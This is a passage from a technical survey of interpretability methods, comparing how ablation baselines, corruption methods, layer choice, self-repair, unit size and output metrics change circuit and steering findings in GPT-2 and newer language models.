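The result also separates the effect of losing information from the effect of spoofing. Replacing the activation with the constant $a^*$ removes all the information it carried about the prompt, as does any other total ablation. If another total ablation has a larger gap, the excess is therefore entirely due to spoofing.

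### A worked case

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half. The model passes this value straight to its output, and the loss is the squared distance from the true value. Replacing the component with a constant $a$ then costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-6)^2 = 1 + (a-5)^2$$

The 1 is the component's variance. It is the lowest average loss that a replacement can reach if it ignores the prompt, so it is the deletion effect. The rest of the loss is spoofing, which disappears at $a = 5$. Resample ablation draws the right value half the time and a value that is off by 2 the other half, so its average loss is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

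| Baseline | Replacement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 | The true value plus noise | 9 |
| Counterfactual from a prompt of the other kind | 6 for 4, and 4 for 6 | 4 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 at random | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
| Optimal | 5 | 1 |

The same component's measured importance ranges from 1 to 26 depending on the replacement value, even with no sampling error. The counterfactual value gives twice the importance that a random draw does because it is wrong every time. Noise gives an importance equal to its variance, so the researcher could have obtained almost any figure by adjusting the noise level.

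The mean equals the optimal constant here because the loss is a squared distance and the output is linear in the component. Li and Janson show that this holds for linear models in general, provided the other terms don't depend on the component's value. Real transformers are highly nonlinear. Suppose that later layers instead compute $(a-5)^2$. Both 4 and 6 then give an output of 1, so the component's value makes no difference and its true importance is 0. Resample and optimal ablation both give the correct importance of 0. Mean ablation inserts 5, which the component never produces, so the output becomes 0 instead of 1 and the measured importance is 1. Zero ablation changes the output to 25 and gives an importance of 576.

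### One component at a time in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured how much this matters by ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI, under six baselines. The loss was the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random, unrelated ones, and one baseline, the counterfactual mean, averaged activations over these prompts. No formula gives the optimal constants, so Li and Janson searched for them by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

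| Baseline | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for about two-thirds of the effect under mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the effect under zero ablation. Researchers who treat the whole effect as the value of the component's information would overestimate that value by a factor of three to nine.

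The last column suggests that changing the baseline partly changes the order of the components' importance, which multiplying every score by the same factor would not do. Counterfactual and zero ablation have a rank correlation of 0.590, so a list of the most important components would look quite different under the two.

Li and Janson take the 0.907 correlation between optimal and counterfactual ablation as evidence for optimal ablation, because they consider a well-constructed counterfactual the best of the earlier measures. That is reasonable, but two baselines can agree without either being right. The two also differ more than the correlation suggests. Their gaps are nearly equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must look far more important under counterfactual ablation.

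Optimal ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because the trained constant may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, which is a reason to take the possibility more seriously than Li and Janson do. The proof shows that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap among total methods, but not that the smallest gap is the right measure of importance. Li and Janson say that there may be no rigorous way to single out one measure.

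### Gaussian noise and token replacement

The corrupted run can also supply a baseline, because in denoising experiments the corruption determines the state of everything that the researcher doesn't restore. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. The first added Gaussian noise to the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The second replaced those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", which makes the prompt a counterfactual.

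Zhang and Nanda began with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Meng and colleagues had used noise in 2022 to argue that the model retrieves facts in its early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at that token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. For every number of layers they tried restoring, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

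On IOI, they corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. When the score was the probability of the correct name, token replacement flagged one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output and three of the four that turn attention away from "John". Noise flagged none of the three copying heads and two of the other four.

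Noise also made one helpful head appear to hurt performance. On clean prompts, head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) helps with the task by attending from the second "John" back to the first, which signals the repetition. Because it is in the first layer, it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its attention pattern largely disappeared under noise.

The heads that copy the name also behaved abnormally under noise. On clean prompts, they give the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly, 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently damaged more than the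 information about which name came twice.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement, with noise only where no suitable token exists. But they don't dismiss results obtained with noise as illusory. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since token replacement gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

The choice of token to corrupt mattered at least as much as the method of corruption. Nearly every version of the experiment identified all three name-copying heads when the first "John" and "Mary" were altered instead of the second "John". Altering the second "John" changes which name is repeated, whereas altering the first two names changes the names that the heads copy.

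Li and Janson revisited factual recall, using a trained constant instead of noise. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise on the subject and 8.7% with the constant. The probability was presumably higher with noise because noisy embeddings still contain some information about the subject. The constant also gave a sharper peak. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise, while the effect in the middle layers was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. This attention peak therefore looked flatter with noise than with the constant, although the MLP peak had looked sharper with noise than with token replacement, so readers can't apply one general correction to old results obtained with noise.

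### Whole circuits

Faithfulness tests replace everything outside a circuit, so they make hundreds of replacements at once. In 2024 Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, which originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. They varied whether to ablate whole components or single edges, whether to use a mean or a counterfactual activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, and whether to ablate circuit components at token positions that the circuit leaves out.

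Replacing activations with counterfactual activations gave lower scores than replacing them with mean activations. The difference was clearly significant for ablated components (*p* = 0.00001) but not for ablated edges. Ignoring the circuit's token positions and ablating everything outside it at every position also lowered the score.

Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating components. This is surprising because edge ablation removes more of the model, including connections between circuit components that aren't part of the circuit themselves. The scores were probably higher because some of those connections shift the output away from the correct answer. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed, with single edges at specified positions, had a median score well above 100%. Taken literally, this means the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly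 than the full model's does. Miller and colleagues suggest that results like this would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

Even the number of prompts behind the mean affects the result. The original test computed its means from about seven prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they used more. The worked case suggests why. If the researcher estimates the mean from *m* prompts, the expected loss is

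$$1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

With one prompt, this is resample ablation, and the loss is 2. The loss falls to 1.14 with seven prompts and 1.01 with 100. A mean from a small reference set therefore keeps some details of its particular prompts, as a resample does. This is sampling error, but once the researcher fixes the reference set, the same error affects every test prompt, and only a larger reference set reduces it.

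Li and Janson used a new search method to look for good IOI circuits under each baseline. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Resample ablation does badly on IOI because the prompts come from several templates, so a random pair can differ at almost every position. Its loss was relatively low on Greater-Than, where all prompts share one template.

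The baseline also affected how the hand-built circuit compared with the best alternatives. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, so the researchers working by hand had come fairly close to the best available. Under the other baselines, automated search found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84% to 85% lower, which makes the hand-built circuit look poor. Li and Janson argue that the comparison under optimal ablation is the accurate one, because the researchers chose the components with a detailed understanding of the mechanism. The gap under the other baselines may also be large because the search can keep an edge simply to avoid the damage its replacement would do, whether or not the edge carries useful information.

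### Newer models under several baselines

Most of these comparisons used GPT-2 models. Two studies from 2026 checked their main findings in newer models under more than one baseline. Both findings held up, though some details changed with the baseline.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from single MLP neurons. They scored each of these parts with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes how gradients pass through the network. They kept the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

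They measured each circuit's necessity and specificity gap. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random set of the same size and type, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. They used zero ablation for the main experiments, then repeated them with activations replaced by their means over the corrupted prompts.

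| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Under either baseline, circuits of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their task, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. Across all pairings of a circuit with a task, the accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

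Finer comparisons between models changed with the ablation baseline. Among the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks, zero ablation gives Qwen3-4B the largest specificity gap of the five models (2.7 points) and Llama-3.2-3B the smallest (−0.6), while mean ablation puts Llama first (2.9) and Qwen last (0.4). With 200 test prompts per task, differences this small are probably within sampling error, so neither baseline supports ranking the models on this measure.

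In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. They then ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. In their main experiments they replaced the ablated activations with counterfactual values, and they repeated the test with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and, in brackets, on tasks in other domains.

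| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

In all twelve cases, ablation does more damage within the domain than outside it, but the amount of damage depends on the baseline. Within a domain, the effects of counterfactual ablation are 2.3 to 8.3 times as large as those of mean or zero ablation. For language neurons, the ratio of same-domain to other-domain damage is 49 under counterfactual ablation, 10 under mean ablation and 12 under zero ablation. Formal reasoning is damaged most under counterfactual and mean ablation, but language is damaged most under zero ablation.

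In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation had a smaller average effect than zero or mean ablation, but in Han and colleagues' study it had by far the largest. The studies used different measures and different kinds of counterfactual. Li and Janson's IOI prompts contained unrelated names, which favour neither of the original answers. Han and colleagues used prompts with the opposite answer, such as "The keys" for "The key", so the replacement pushes the model towards a mistake, as they note. Their counterfactual resembles the one in the worked case, which was wrong every time. The term "counterfactual ablation" therefore doesn't fully describe a baseline unless the researcher also describes the matched prompts.

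Selection probably adds to the difference, because Han and colleagues chose the neurons with the largest estimated effects under counterfactual replacement and then found large effects using the same kind of replacement. The mean and zero baselines played no part in the selection, so their results are better evidence for the pattern, even though the effects are smaller.

### What makes a claim robust to the baseline

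The findings that held up in both 2026 studies are comparisons between ablations that use the same baseline, such as ablating a task's own circuit versus another task's. If the baseline adds roughly the same amount of damage to both results, subtracting one from the other removes it. An absolute figure, such as 87% of the logit difference recovered, still includes the effect of that damage.

Comparing circuits under the same baseline does not always cancel the baseline's effect. Li and Janson compared the hand-built IOI circuit with automated circuits, using the same baseline for both in each comparison, and the difference still ranged from 29% to 85% depending on the baseline. The baseline did not affect the circuits equally because the search had fitted the automated ones to it, an advantage the hand-built circuit lacked.

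A change of 4 to 7 points between baselines can erase a specificity gap of 1 or 2 points, but not one of about 30 points. Changing the baseline can also move components near the cut-off of a ranked list on or off the list.

The strength of a check also depends on which baselines it includes. Zero and mean ablation both insert a value that doesn't depend on the individual prompt, so they could share an error that a counterfactual would expose. Li and Subramani tested only those two. Han and colleagues tested a broader range of baselines, but on only one model.

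The choice of replacement value can also affect how discovery methods rank against each other. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of a model's components directly. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep and shifts the rest towards their activations on a counterfactual prompt. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. The method's edge-level version came first on the MIB benchmark with 5.6, a large lead over the runner-up's 1.95, but MIB also uses counterfactual replacements to score circuits. A researcher who plans to test circuits with zero or mean ablation should compare the methods again under that baseline before relying on the benchmark's ranking.

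## The layer, the point of intervention and the size of the ablated part

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher has to decide where in the network to insert it. They can intervene on one layer or several at once, before or after the step that mixes the attention heads, and on anything from a whole MLP block to a single neuron.

### One layer or several at once

In the factual-recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, restoring one MLP layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15, while restoring a sliding window of several adjacent layers gave a clear one. With a window of five, a peak at layer 16 means only that something in layers 14 to 18 matters.

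In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a whole window of layers at once with adding up the effects of restoring each layer in it separately. With Gaussian noise as the corruption and the probability of the right answer as the metric, the peak effect from restoring the whole window was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across their other corruption methods and metrics, it was typically at least 20% higher.

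They suggest two reasons. The layers may together carry out a step that none can carry out alone. Patching a window also stops the layers inside it from adding corrupted output, whereas after a single-layer patch the next layer still reads a mostly corrupted residual stream.

Even in a completely linear network, the joint effect can differ from the sum, because a change in one layer alters what the next one computes. Suppose that restoring layer 1 adds $d_1$ to the score directly, and that layer 2 responds by adding a further $kd_1$. The rest of the difference between layer 2's clean and corrupted outputs is worth $d_2$. The possible patches then give

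$$\text{layer 1 alone: } d_1 + kd_1 \qquad \text{layer 2 alone: } d_2 + kd_1 \qquad \text{both: } d_1 + d_2 + kd_1$$

Restoring layer 2 alone still adds $kd_1$, because its saved clean output was computed from a clean layer 1. The sum of the single effects therefore includes $kd_1$ twice, while the joint effect includes it once. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1 and $k$ is 0.5, the sum is 3.0 and the joint effect is 2.5. If $k$ is −0.5, so that layer 2 counteracts layer 1, the sum is 1.0 and the joint effect is 1.5. The joint effect would thus be larger than the sum if later layers counteracted earlier ones.

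Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single effects are small.

### Self-repair

Later layers often counteract a change in earlier ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything downstream held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers recompute.

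For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation might also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing output. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would appear to contribute only 0.6 in an ablation experiment.

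The compensation took two forms. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of the response there came from the MLP layers, mostly through this weaker suppression rather than through substitution for the ablated layer.

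The original IOI study suggested that dropout caused the backup heads it found. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual heads and ordinary text. On a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia-1B, many heads showed self-repair, though it was imperfect and varied from token to token. The same held across model families and sizes. Even heads in the last layer showed it. No attention or MLP layer comes after them, so only the final normalisation, which rescales the whole stream before the model computes its logits, could compensate.

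Self-repair biases comparisons between layers, because layers differ in how much of the network remains to compensate for them. Measuring direct effects instead doesn't solve the problem, since a direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later layers. In McGrath and colleagues' model, the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

The same process can undo steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the output towards some concept. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer shifted the representation there, but the shift faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering at a range of layers did change the behaviour. A researcher who had tried only the single layer might have concluded that the direction had no influence on the model.

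### Layers for reading, editing and steering

Researchers often locate information in a model so that they can change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used their patching results to decide which layer to edit with ROME, a method that replaces a stored fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether patching results predict where an edit will work. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they measured the patching effect at each layer and edited the fact at nine layers.

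At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with larger patching effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching effect as a predictor raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because average success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, which left little for the patching effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found that patching results didn't predict editing success with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Patching results did predict success when they redesigned the edit to resemble the patching experiment, with a noised prompt and the true answer as the target, though the choice of layer was still the better predictor.

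Steering can also fail at a layer where a concept is easy to read. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations at one layer, and researchers often steer at the layer where their probe is most accurate. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), probe accuracy on Gemma-2-2B exceeded 93% at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Steering at the middle layer, the usual default, also failed. At layer 13 of 26, it didn't change the completion of "Big Ben is located in", while at layer 22 it changed the completion to "Paris".

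Billa proposes a different way to choose the layer, which is to apply the model's own final output step to each intermediate layer and steer where this readout most often gives the right answer. The table compares the layers chosen this way, and by a variant that adds a learned correction at each layer, with the best layer from an exhaustive search of Gemma-2-2B.

| Type of prompt | Best layer | Plain readout | Share of best effect | Corrected readout | Share of best effect |
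|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word forms | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The plain readout works well for four of the five types, but for geography it is off by three layers and loses almost all of the effect. A failed attempt at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a concept can't be steered. The steering directions for analogies and word forms are based on only three and four target prompts, respectively, so those rows are less certain.

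Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that steering in the right zone is about 26 times as effective as steering where a probe reads best. They steered Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, audio and images, towards joy on 30 prompts and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the output.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
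|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 (best for the probe) | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 comes from comparing four layers with one. Between single layers, the ratio is about 7, which is very uncertain because neither single-layer effect is distinguishable from zero. The evidence that steering at layer 27 has little effect is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

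Across the three models in the study, the best steering layer fell between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best probing layer ranged from 29% to 100%. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and results from speech recognition don't suggest a simple one. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), probe accuracy and steering benefit were uncorrelated across the layers of Whisper for the speaker's sex or gender, but had a correlation of 0.64 for age in HuBERT, another speech model.

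### The best of many layers

Since nobody can reliably predict the right layer, researchers try many and report the best. This inflates the result, because the best layer is selected partly for sampling error in its favor.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with a true effect of 0.20 and an independent standard error of 0.10. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected effect at the winning layer is

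$$0.20 + 2.07 \times 0.10 \approx 0.41$$

This is twice the true effect, which is the same at every layer. If the true effects were all zero, the largest estimate would still average 0.21, and there would be an 81% chance that at least one layer reached significance at the 5% level.

Errors at different layers are usually correlated because they come from the same prompts. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is multiplied by √0.1, and the winning layer's estimated effect averages about 0.27. Using more prompts also reduces the inflation, which is proportional to the standard error. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one half of the prompts and report its effect measured on the other half, since the chance errors that favored it in the first half don't carry over.

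The problem can be negligible for probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When the best layer was chosen on one set of held-out data and scored on another, its AUROC was at most 0.006 higher than that of the study's preset layer, in every model and for every concept. One typical score was 0.978 with a 95% interval of 0.969 to 0.987, which gives a standard error of about 0.005, so chance could do little to inflate the best layer's score.

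A drop in score on new data can also have causes other than selection. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested probes at 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for predicting whether the model's answer to a medical question is correct. The best probe, at layer 21, scored 0.716 on the data used to choose it and 0.610 on an independent test set. Liu attributes the gap mainly to a difference in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. That is plausible, because the score varied by only about 0.005 in cross-validation, and picking the best of 32 layers with errors of that size would add only about 0.01.

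Steering experiments are more exposed to chance in the choice of layer. The effect at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-Omni has a standard error of about 0.08. If a researcher scanned all 28 layers with independent errors of that size, chance alone would put the layer with the largest measured effect about 0.16 above a typical layer, which is as large as the effect measured at layer 18.

### Before or after the output projection

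A researcher can choose the right layer and the right head and still remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a vector $z$ of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream:

$$y = zW_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_h$ consists of the 64 rows of $W_O$ that multiply it. Setting $z_h$ to zero ablates the head and removes exactly one term from the sum.

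The vector $y$ also has 768 numbers, but the projection has already mixed the heads, so every number in $y$ contains a contribution from all 12. If $y$ is split into 12 blocks of 64, zeroing one block removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place.

For example, suppose there are two heads with one number each, and $z = (2, 3)$. If the projection returns the sum and the difference of the two numbers, then $y = (5, -1)$.

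| Intervention | Resulting $y$ | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero head 1 before the projection | (3, −3) | (2, 2), head 1's contribution |
| Zero the first number after the projection | (0, −1) | (5, 0), a mixture of both heads |

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the wrong version in existing code and compared it with the correct one on a copying task. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five heads with the largest effects did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

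More prompts would only have made the wrong numbers more precise, and repeating the experiment with the same code would have reproduced them. Ablating a whole layer as a sanity check would probably have missed the error, because zeroing all 12 blocks removes all the heads' contributions whether it is done before or after the projection. A direct test of the code does catch the error. Huang checks that the intervention zeroes the requested 64 numbers at the projection's input and leaves the other 704 unchanged.

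Ablating 64 arbitrary channels of a mixed output is a mistake, because no researcher would want to know its effect. The choice between zero and mean ablation is different, since researchers can use either to answer a reasonable question. A multiverse analysis should exclude the faulty ablation, which would only add meaningless spread.

### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons

The size of the unit is a more legitimate choice, and it affects what kind of circuit a researcher finds. The models in Li and Subramani's experiments had 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions.

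For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they treated the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. They defined consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The table lists the median consistency next to the specificity gap under zero ablation.

| Units | Scoring method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
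| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

With large units, nearly the same circuit appears for every prompt, but also for every task. A circuit made of neurons is specific to its task but covers very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. A researcher who studied only one size of unit could report either that circuits are stable across prompts or that they are specific to a task, and would miss the other result.

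Part of the overlap between tasks follows from the number of units of each type. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, so the top 10% of its 234 units is about 23. In the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the units were MLP blocks. If all 23 units are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 20 of the 26 blocks, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are.

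Li and Subramani also ablated only the units that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. This did about as much damage to other tasks as to the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the units removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Ablating the IOI neurons left IOI accuracy unchanged, an exception that is not visible in the averages for neurons.

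In their experiments, two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, applied to the same task, produced circuits of heads and MLP blocks with an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG selects many of the same MLP blocks for every task. If two papers use different methods and report different circuits for two tasks, the difference is not evidence that the model handles the tasks differently.

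### Whole outputs and single edges

A similar choice arises when researchers test a circuit made of edges. An edge-level test preserves only the edges that the discovery algorithm selected and ablates the rest. A source-level test preserves every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. In GPT-2 small, 409 edges leave each head in the first layer, so if the algorithm selects one of them, a source-level test also preserves the other 408.

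Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy for the edges that appeared in all five conditions of their word-frequency experiment. Depending on the model, these shared edges reached an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model to 85 in the largest. An incomplete set of edges can therefore score almost perfectly if the test also restores the missing ones.

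The source-level score is a reasonable measure of whether the chosen components are enough when all their edges work. It is inflated only when used as evidence about the selected edges. Preserving more edges doesn't always raise the score. In Miller and colleagues' retest of the IOI circuit, ablating whole components preserved more edges than ablating individual edges did, but gave lower scores. A researcher therefore can't correct a source-level score by subtracting a standard amount, and has to run the edge-level test.

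## The metric that scores the output

After choosing what to ablate and how, a researcher still has to choose a metric that reduces the model's output to a single score. For GPT-2 small, that output is about 50,000 logits for the next token. In Mahale's large grid of analyses of that model, the choice of metric affected the conclusion more than any other single choice.

### Five metrics

In the table, *P* is the full model's probability distribution over next tokens, *Q* is the altered model's, and "Mary" is the correct answer.

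| Metric | Score on one prompt | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Equal changes to both names, and changes to any other token |
| Probability | *Q*(Mary) | Most changes when the probability is already near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | ln *Q*(Mary) | Most changes when the probability is already near 1 |
| KL divergence | Sum over all tokens *t* of *P*(*t*) ln(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)) | Whether the change helped or hurt the correct answer |
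| Accuracy | 1 if "Mary" has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Any change that leaves the top-ranked token in place |

Log-probability and KL divergence use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In denoising experiments, Zhang and Nanda score a patch by how much it reduces the KL divergence from the clean run. This score is negative if the patch increases the divergence.

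### A fall of 2 in the logit difference

If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible tokens, a logit difference of *d* would give "Mary" a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference by 2, from 6 to 4 on one prompt and from 1 to −1 on another.

| Metric | From 6 to 4 | From 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in probability | 0.016 | 0.46 |
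| Fall in log-probability | 0.016 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0.011 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | No change | Right to wrong |

The probability falls about 30 times as far on the second prompt, although the ablation changed the logits by the same amount on both. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. Apart from the final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that directly lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 adds about 1 to the logit difference, however confident the model already is.

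The other metrics can place an effect at different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, patch GPT-2 medium as it completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The correct answer's rank jumps around layer 15, where its logit passes those of the last tokens ranked above it. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. The log-probability then levels off, because the answer is already the model's top guess.

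### Components that hurt performance

The IOI circuit includes two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push the model away from the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement with noise on the second "John", they also tested whether patching finds these two heads under each of three metrics.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads flagged as helpful | Heads flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
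| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5 | 2 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5 | 1 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 6 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 4 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 3 | 3 |

With token replacement, the three metrics gave different results only for head 11.10, which the probability metric did not flag as harmful. The corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching this head had an effect of −0.022, which removed about three-quarters of that probability, but the threshold for flagging a harmful head was −0.027.

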